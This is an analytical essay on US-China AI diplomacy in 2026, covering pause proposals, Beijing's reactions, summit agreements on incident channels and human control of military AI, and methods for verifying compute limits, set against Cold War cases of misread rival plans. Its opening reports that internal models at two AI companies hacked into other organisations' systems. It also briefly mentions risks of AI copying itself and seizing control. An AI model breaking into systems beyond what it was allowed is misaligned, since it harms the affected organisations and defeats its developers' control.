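The dispute of September 2026 followed a series of accidents. In July OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked into other organisations' systems. The companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging Washington to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not explain how to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

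On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in talks with China on AI later that month, rejected the idea of a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was answering the general call for a slowdown, not Amodei's essay, which came out the following weekend.

Amodei wanted AI companies to advance more slowly for safety and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips, and urged a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could while preserving American companies' lead.

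These requests contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month and closes in two years, or in eight months if the lead is only four months. Anyone who wanted a long slowdown and also feared Chinese leadership would need either China's agreement or a way to slow China without it, and Amodei asked for both. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

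But someone who cared only about keeping China behind, and who thought talk of safety made this sound better, could have written the same essay. A reader in Beijing needed other evidence to judge whether the concern for safety was sincere.

### Beijing's reply

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further and called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

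Over the next two days the paper developed this reading through interviews with Chinese experts. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quoted Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing technological advantage. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported the view that Amodei and the officials who opposed him shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said they all wanted their rivals to.

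The central claim was correct, since Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to hold China back. His terms were also unequal, because the leading country would choose how far to slow down while the other would have to accept staying behind. Beijing therefore had reason to dislike the essay even if it understood it correctly.

The claim that American officials and companies were on the same side was much weaker. Both wanted to keep the American lead, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Trump described critics of AI as "very negative forces" raising scenarios that would not happen. That summer, his administration had used export controls to take Anthropic's strongest models off the market for weeks. It also exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the secret framework it used to review American ones. In September 2026, Washington was therefore restricting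 the release of American models more tightly than that of Chinese ones, though its chip controls were stricter toward China. Jervis described the error of seeing a single plan behind such inconsistent policies.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi that Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat others. Zhou was describing mirror-imaging, and Zhou's colleagues were open to the same charge. Their only evidence that Amodei was insincere was their own expectation of what a company in his position would want.

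Americans could also misread the reply. Global Times is owned by the party's main newspaper, but its experts do not make policy. On 15 September, the day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI. Lim (2026) argued in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wanted an equal seat where global standards are set. The ministry's statement fits that argument, since it attacked confrontation but did not deny the risks.

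### Would China have paused?

As a forecast, Bessent's statement was plausible. No Chinese official had publicly offered a pause, and a country that is behind has less reason than its rival to want one that would keep it there. But he stated it as fact before his delegation had asked the Chinese government. The Center for American Progress notes that his remark assumed China would not cooperate internationally. If China did cooperate, his argument against a pause would no longer hold.

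Bessent and Ma were each sure that the other's country would keep racing, and each concluded that his own had no choice but to race too. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma in which both sides would prefer that nobody race. In that situation, such statements can help bring about the race they predict. A Chinese official who had thought American restraint as likely as not would have thought it less likely after hearing the Treasury Secretary rule it out.

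### Chinese safety statements in American eyes

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated a year later. The first edition already listed the risk that AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. The second put more emphasis on catastrophic misuse and risks from open-source models. The framework is nonbinding guidance, and in authority it ranks somewhere between a panel report and an official plan.

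Speeches attract more notice abroad, though not always for their safety passages. When Xi opened the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, headlines focused on his call for openness, which most observers took as support for China's free models. He also said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress reports that some experts read this as a hint that Beijing might restrict its open models if they became dangerous.

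The think tank offered a different explanation. It supposed that the Communist Party feared chaos that might threaten its rule, and that the Party worried less about Chinese laboratories, which it believed it could manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. This is a guess about motives, and the think tank favoured a slowdown, so it had reason to look for signs that China might cooperate. But the guess does have the merit of not depending on Chinese goodwill, since a government that cares only about its own survival could still want to know how OpenAI contains its models.

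Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. An American safety researcher usually means a system that escapes its developers' control, while a Chinese official might mean that or a technology that escapes the control of the authorities. Two delegations could therefore sincerely agree to keep AI under human control and mean different things by it.

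Chinese state television gave Americans more to work with around the beginning of September. In a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the coming talks, the broadcaster set out two principles:

- The two sides should first separate a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition.
- Before asking China to accept rules, the United States should show that the same rules bind its own companies. It should investigate firms such as Anthropic, publish how they identify misuse and submit them to outside audits.

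The Center for American Progress thought the second condition was mostly met already. State attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI, campaigners were suing to make the government publish its framework, and Illinois had passed its audit law. This assessment was generous, because the investigations had not yet produced findings, the framework was still secret, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. A Chinese official who checked would have found that the American rules were still being prepared and were not yet in force.

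Beijing's conduct is better evidence than its pledges of how much it worries about AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, so a government deeply afraid of losing control of AI would have had a reason to stop the release. October's draft export controls did not restrict open-source work either. Perhaps Chinese officials thought that models of that strength were still safe enough to release openly. Either way, their fear had not yet held back Chinese companies in any way that foreigners could observe.

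### The Washington summit

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation. American and Chinese specialists judged them differently. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to their "uncertain promise", while a commentary published by Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework.

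US and Chinese economic officials met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of trade consultations. AI safety therefore reached the two presidents alongside tariffs and coal, which made it easier for each side to suspect the other of using it to bargain.

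Both governments published the results within a day of the visit's end on 25 September. They had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprinted the two texts, which are nearly identical but differ in name and date. The table adds the November meeting in Shenzhen, where the accounts differed more.

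| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, Shenzhen | Both presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

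The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that the United States and China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, still uses "AI". Foreign readers could previously tell from the term whether an American paper was about ordinary software or machines far beyond human ability. Now a Chinese translator who finds "super intelligence" in an American document has to work out which of the two it means.

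Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. In the July accidents, an American company's model broke into other organisations' computers, and neither text makes clear whether Washington should have called Beijing about it. A government that called would reveal something about its companies' abilities and weaknesses.

A channel also works only if both sides choose to use it honestly. Soviet officials hid the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a telephone line to Washington would probably not have led them to disclose it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. But an incident channel would be useful if each government wanted to show that an attack by a runaway system was an accident, because both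 would then have a reason to use it.

The two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Like the AI channel, this was a promise to arrange something later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details and the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the working-level arrangements were worthwhile.

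### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in the next round on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

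Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

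Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the Chinese government's same-day account, contains no such agreement. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, an exchange of testing methods or a completed round of the dialogue. Xi may have agreed in general terms that Bessent then made more specific, or the Chinese side may have accepted the military point but preferred not to publicize it. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons.

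Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" military actions and operations. Warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person's approval. The first wording might forbid such a gun, if its software counts as AI, while the second would almost certainly allow it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

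On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he may have been right. But the Chinese experts who had seen containment behind American talk of safety had no reason to change their view. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

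### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model's aims match those of the people responsible for it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

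Ma's prediction that no company would slow down held for about eleven weeks, until Anthropic delayed training. In practice, the prediction was closer to right. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work were continuing.

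The delay is still a better signal than a speech, because Anthropic immediately gave up time it cannot recover. It had also just sold shares to the public, and those investors may object to waiting for products. But an insincere company might accept a six-week delay for good publicity, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word about what its computers are doing. No reaction from the Chinese government or Chinese state media had surfaced by 5 December, so it is too early to tell whether anyone in Beijing has changed their mind about Amodei.

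### What a rival could check

Like biological laboratories, data centres can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. But training a large AI model is easier for inspectors to detect, because it takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide.

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common training chip, Nvidia's H100, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. With cooling, those chips would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

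*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by how much cooperation they need.

| Cooperation needed | Methods | What they can show | What they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs and financial records, whistleblowers | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how large | What it is computing |
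| Permission to visit | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies | The number of chips, and the records of their use | Sites that nobody declared |
| Changes to the chips | Location tracking, automatic reports from the chip | Where a chip is and how hard it is working | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with |

To learn what a data centre is computing, an inspector needs evidence from the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get it:

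1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on.
2. The company keeps enough information about every training run to show how it arrived at each of those records.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and check that their records match a run the company has declared, partly by repeating pieces of the calculation.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

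Inspectors can detect cheating by checking surprisingly few chips at random. If a cheat secretly diverts 10,000 of the 200,000 chips at a declared site, or 5 percent, the chance that 60 randomly chosen chips include none of them is 0.95 to the 60th power, which is under 5 percent. If the cheat diverted only 1,000 chips, the same inspection would miss all of them about three times in four, but the forbidden run would take nearly eight years.

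That reasoning holds only if the limit is high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that his company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at that level would not have stopped them. If the governments lowered it to 10²⁵, the cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of that size in about 290 days and would probably escape the inspectors. As training methods improve, the limit has to be lower to be useful, which makes it harder to verify.

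Other layers of checking could make up some of the difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ones, which rely on security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. Much of this technology has yet to be built or tested, according to the paper, and it needs safeguards against abuse. China is developing its own chips, so an agreement would also need monitoring features in Chinese chips that Americans could trust, and in American chips that the Chinese could trust.

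The promises of late 2026 vary in how easily others can check them. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a new model. The training delay is harder to confirm, since the company can run smaller experiments on the same machines and use much the same amount of electricity. Human control over military decisions is harder still to confirm, because an army could remove the human by changing its software, which satellites could not detect. Of the steps that the Center for American Progress proposed before the September talks, the easiest to check was a promise by both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, since each could read what the other published.

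The six American companies have agreed to hire auditors, who will see more than any foreign government could. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors' work could partly meet Chinese state television's call for public, third-party audits, but only if they publish their findings.

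## What the cases share, where they differ, and when the alarm was right

The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case, from the missile gap to the AI safety pledges of 2026.

| Case | What was the document? | How did the rival read it? | What did the reader do next? | What did later evidence show? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile gap | Soviet boasts; a leaked American panel report | A large Soviet lead in ICBMs | Sped up Polaris and Minuteman | Four Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
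| Biological weapons | Nixon's pledge, then a treaty | A cover, according to KGB briefings | Secretly expanded its own programme | America kept its pledge, and Soviet leaders probably knew |
| Shuttle and Buran | NASA's flight forecasts | A cover for military missions | Built Buran | The savings were illusory and the bombing role imaginary |
| Fifth Generation | A committee report, then funded research | A bid to dominate computing | Started research programmes in America and Europe | Good basic research, little economic effect |
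| Strategic Defense Initiative | A speech, then funded research | Part of a plan to upset the nuclear balance | Planned a large reply and built little of it | No shield, though a partial one could have been a threat |
| Made in China 2025 | An official plan with an advisory roadmap | A drive to dominate key industries | Imposed tariffs | Broadly right, but too literal |
| China's 2017 AI plan | An official plan with aspirational targets | A race to lead in AI, for some a race to AGI | Cited it for budgets and against regulation | Real ambition, no known crash programme for AGI |
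| American AI papers | Advice, private essays, some official plans | In 2016, a national priority; since 2024, unknown | Probably hastened the 2017 plan | The advice of 2016 was not settled policy |
| AI safety pledges | Mostly cheap talk | A cover for holding rivals back | Kept competing, and agreed to talk | Too early to tell |

Most of these readers got something wrong. It does not follow that their mistakes caused what they did next.

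### Did the mistake cause the reaction?

Some programmes went ahead even after officials had reason to doubt the threat, which suggests that misreading was not their only cause. Kennedy's officials kept expanding missile production after the September 1961 estimate showed that the Soviet Union had no lead. DARPA's director came home from Japan unworried but still used the Japanese threat to win money from Congress. The Soviet leadership approved the arms industry's response to SDI in 1985, although Soviet physicists doubted that even prototype beam weapons would appear before about 2000.

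The best explanation for Strategic Computing and the Soviet reply to SDI is that agencies wanted funding. Kahn was already suggesting a large programme when the Japanese presented theirs, and the Soviet laser craft Skif was seven years older than Reagan's speech. When a programme is older than the foreign paper its sponsors cite, they are probably using the paper to justify something they already wanted. The Soviet biological programme is similar, since its main scientific sponsor wanted money for genetics.

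Elections and lobbying matter most in the American response to China. Trump had campaigned on trade before American newspapers noticed Made in China 2025, and companies on both sides of the chip-control debate cited China's ambitions.

Caution is harder to dismiss as an explanation because it requires no bad motive. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Suppose that arming means a loss of 10 and facing a real threat unprepared means a loss of 100. Arming is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above 10 percent, so a sensible government may arm against a threat it thinks is probably imaginary.

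Garthoff objects that the analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed and almost never asked whether American preparations would change them. If arming also provokes the rival into a reply that costs another 15, the threshold for arming rises from a 10 percent chance of a real threat to 25 percent. A government that puts the chance at 20 percent should therefore arm if it expects no such reply, but wait if it does.

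Misreading mattered most for Buran. Soviet institutes had found little economic sense in such a craft, and the decree that ordered it gave the American military use of space as its first reason. If Moscow had known that NASA was mostly fighting for its own survival, it would have had much less reason to pay for Buran. Soviet leaders acted partly out of caution, because they did not know what the shuttle was for. An exaggerated view of the Japanese project also contributed a good deal to Britain's Alvey Programme and the American consortium MCC, though Japanese competition in chips was real.

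The missile gap needs several causes: a well-founded worry about bombers on open runways, the false forecasts and the rivalry between the services.

These explanations also depend on one another, because an agency can win support by invoking a threat only if others believe in it. Many members of Congress believed in the Japanese threat and many Soviet scientists believed in the American one, though some of the officials who invoked these threats probably did not.

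### Why false alarms are famous

These cases are a poor guide to how often governments misread each other, because people remember false alarms for being false. Suppose governments raise 100 alarms, of which 30 are false. If historians write books about 20 of the false alarms and 10 of the sound ones, two-thirds of the famous alarms will be false, even though 70 of the 100 were sound.

Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 percent and loses. Nobody can tell from one battle whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual remedy is to look at all the battles in which generals gave that figure and count how many they won. Nobody seems to have done the same for governments' readings of foreign plans. This is difficult even for intelligence estimates. Abbot Smith, a senior CIA estimator,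 wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that audiences always asked him for the agency's score, and that his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

Writers who warn against arms races add to the problem by collecting mistaken ones. *Are you really in a race?*, an online essay about AI, describes the missile gap and the race for the atomic bomb at length and asks readers for more cases, but gives only one short paragraph to the opposite error, failing to notice a real race. It also counts the Soviet biological programme as at least partly a mistaken race, but the evidence about what Soviet leaders knew makes that doubtful.

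Even large mistakes about a rival often have little effect, and Garthoff describes some forgotten examples. During the 1950s, American analysts overestimated the Soviet submarine force and wrongly expected Soviet aircraft carriers. They also underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers and, for some years, the size of the Soviet army. Garthoff judges that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy.

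### The bomb that came early

On 24 August 1949 the CIA repeated its view that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one five days later. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the error to October 1946, when analysts guessed that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. As the analysts studied the question, they moved towards the later year, which made their forecasts more precise but less accurate. An estimate from this period, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, calls a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". British analysts came closer, with an estimate of January 1951.

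The analysts had no Soviet paper to misread, because Moscow published nothing useful on the subject. They reasoned from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, and they used the American project's timetable to estimate the Soviet one. Their estimate did not account for what Soviet spies had learned or for the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

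The analysts trusted the geology even though they had better evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In early 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was making uranium metal, and it was enough for as much as 60 tons of metal a month. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a known uranium plant.

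Washington did at least find out about the Soviet test quickly. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for a way to detect foreign tests, and according to the National Security Archive, an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. This precaution gave the Soviets nothing to react to, and it detected their test even though the forecast was wrong.

The same CIA office was right on a bigger question when it judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. In April 1950 it concluded that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to start a war. The military intelligence services and the State Department objected, and Garthoff reports that the CIA gave way within two months. By December, during the Korean War, the agencies were warning that Moscow might already have decided on a general war. The surprise of 1949 must have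 made a calm view harder to defend.

### Too low in the 1960s

Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, tested the belief that the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and then armed against the exaggeration. For his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he gathered every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers he could find in the Secretary of Defense's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He compared these with what the Soviets deployed and found that the forecasts were systematically too low (Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*).

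In a second essay, from 1976, he looked more closely at ICBMs. Forecasters already knew about the silos finished or under construction, so he counted only the additions they had to predict. The Secretaries had predicted about a third of the silos the Soviets went on to add, and the forecasts got worse over the years.

Wohlstetter used an invented example to explain why some analysts wrongly thought the forecasts had improved. A rival adds 100 launchers every year, and a forecaster always predicts it will add 10. In the first year the forecast total is 10 and the true total is 100. In the tenth year the forecaster counts the 900 existing launchers, adds 10, and predicts 910 against a true total of 1,000. The forecast total has risen from 10 percent of the true total to 91 percent, but the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the launchers added each year.

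Garthoff, who thought most later alarms about Soviet power exaggerated, gives figures that bear Wohlstetter out.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

An article in The New York Review of Books replied to Wohlstetter that Soviet forces had very rarely exceeded the worst case in American estimates. That is wrong for ICBMs in these years, when the true number was above the top of the estimated range every time. But Wohlstetter's starting date helps his argument because it leaves out the missile gap. CIA historians judge that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them before.

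Wohlstetter suspected that officials were over-correcting for the missile gap. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress of the gap and warned against inflated forecasts, then gave a forecast for 1967 that proved about 120 silos too low. The analysts also assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The March 1963 estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), said that Soviet leaders would not accept inferiority, but predicted that they would make up the difference by other means, perhaps with missile defences.

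Wohlstetter went further and denied that there had been much of a race. American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) has since revived his work to argue that American weapons do not provoke Soviet or Russian ones. The forecasts only weakly support that argument. The United States added 1,060 missile launchers and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. The Soviet increase looks very much like a reaction, and a larger one than the analysts had expected.

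The low forecasts then helped cause the next high ones. When the Soviet force kept growing, critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 the agency let Team B, a panel of outside hard-liners, write a rival estimate. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. The panel also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet way of finding submarines as ominous in itself. In these years many Americans came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy theirs in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) rejects that alarm.

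### The German bomb and the cybernetics scare

The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt of the danger. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, German experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late for the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Steury remarks in passing that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which is hard to reconcile with that decision.

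Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, eight months before the Germans made their decision. There was not yet a German decision to misread, and the Bulletin's article accepts that the scientists were right to act on what they knew. Caution therefore explains the start of the project better than error does, but it does not explain why the work went on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, until the United States had dropped two bombs on Japan. The programme outlasted the threat that had justified it, as Kennedy's missiles did.

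The cybernetics scare, by contrast, concerned a plan that failed. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, and in the early 1960s the Soviet Communist Party hoped to use it to run the economy through a national computer network. The CIA set up a panel to investigate. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, warned in a memo that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology", with self-teaching computers managing whole industries. The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, which quotes the memo, blames the scheme's failure on Soviet bureaucracy. According to Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, cybernetics had become a shallow fashion by the end of the decade.

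The cybernetics scare suggests that misreading a rival's plan is not enough to start a race. The Soviet plan was grand, an official close to the president was alarmed, and there was a secret inquiry, but the United States started nothing on the scale of Minuteman in response. The scare may have helped American computing, as the title of Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) implies. The response was probably mild partly because no armed service had a programme waiting that it could use this threat to justify, and few American companies wanted the government to manage industry by computer. The Cuban missile crisis, the same year, also gave the White House more urgent things to think about.

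### What leaders and analysts look at

*Knowing the Adversary*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, is the most systematic study of how governments judge their adversaries. It examines British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo searched 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for the evidence that leaders and intelligence agencies relied on when they judged what the other side wanted.

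*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) tests three accounts of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. Under the behaviour thesis, they infer intentions from costly actions, as costly-signalling theory predicts. Under the capabilities thesis, they look at the adversary's weapons. Under Yarhi-Milo's own account, selective attention, people notice what their beliefs and jobs prepare them to notice. The documents gave strong support to selective attention and mixed support to the other two. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies counted weapons, because they were organised to do so, and inferred intentions from the count.

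According to an interview in *Q&A* (Debenedetti 2016), leaders put great weight on meeting each other and often disregard their own experts. This would help explain some odd features of the cases. Leaders can't count a published plan as they count weapons, or meet it as they meet a rival, so they may take little notice until someone makes it vivid. Feigenbaum's book did that for the Fifth Generation, and AlphaGo's victory may have done more to draw leaders' attention in Beijing than any White House report.

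The observers in all three of her cases were British or American, so her results may not hold for Soviet or Chinese leaders. She also studied judgements of intentions in general, and reading a rival's published plans is only one part of making them.

### When suspicion was sound

Washington was broadly right about Made in China 2025, and American intelligence agencies were right about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Some suspicion of generous offers was also justified. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a work by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The objection had some merit, because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were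 working. Chinese commentators made much the same complaint about Amodei's proposals in September 2026.

The justified alarms were mostly based on spending or physical evidence. Chinese cities were spending on the industries in the plan, and people in Sverdlovsk had died. The calcium from Bitterfeld was also physical evidence, and it was a better guide than the geology. The worst errors came when analysts assumed what a rival wanted and inferred from that what it was building.

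A rival's public statement can sometimes be checked in the same way. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by a third, from 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was 4,325,000, so his starting figure looked false. Allen Dulles ordered a new study, and CIA analysts pressed the military services to justify their numbers in detail, which in many cases they could not. By May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct", although he was still lying about his missiles.
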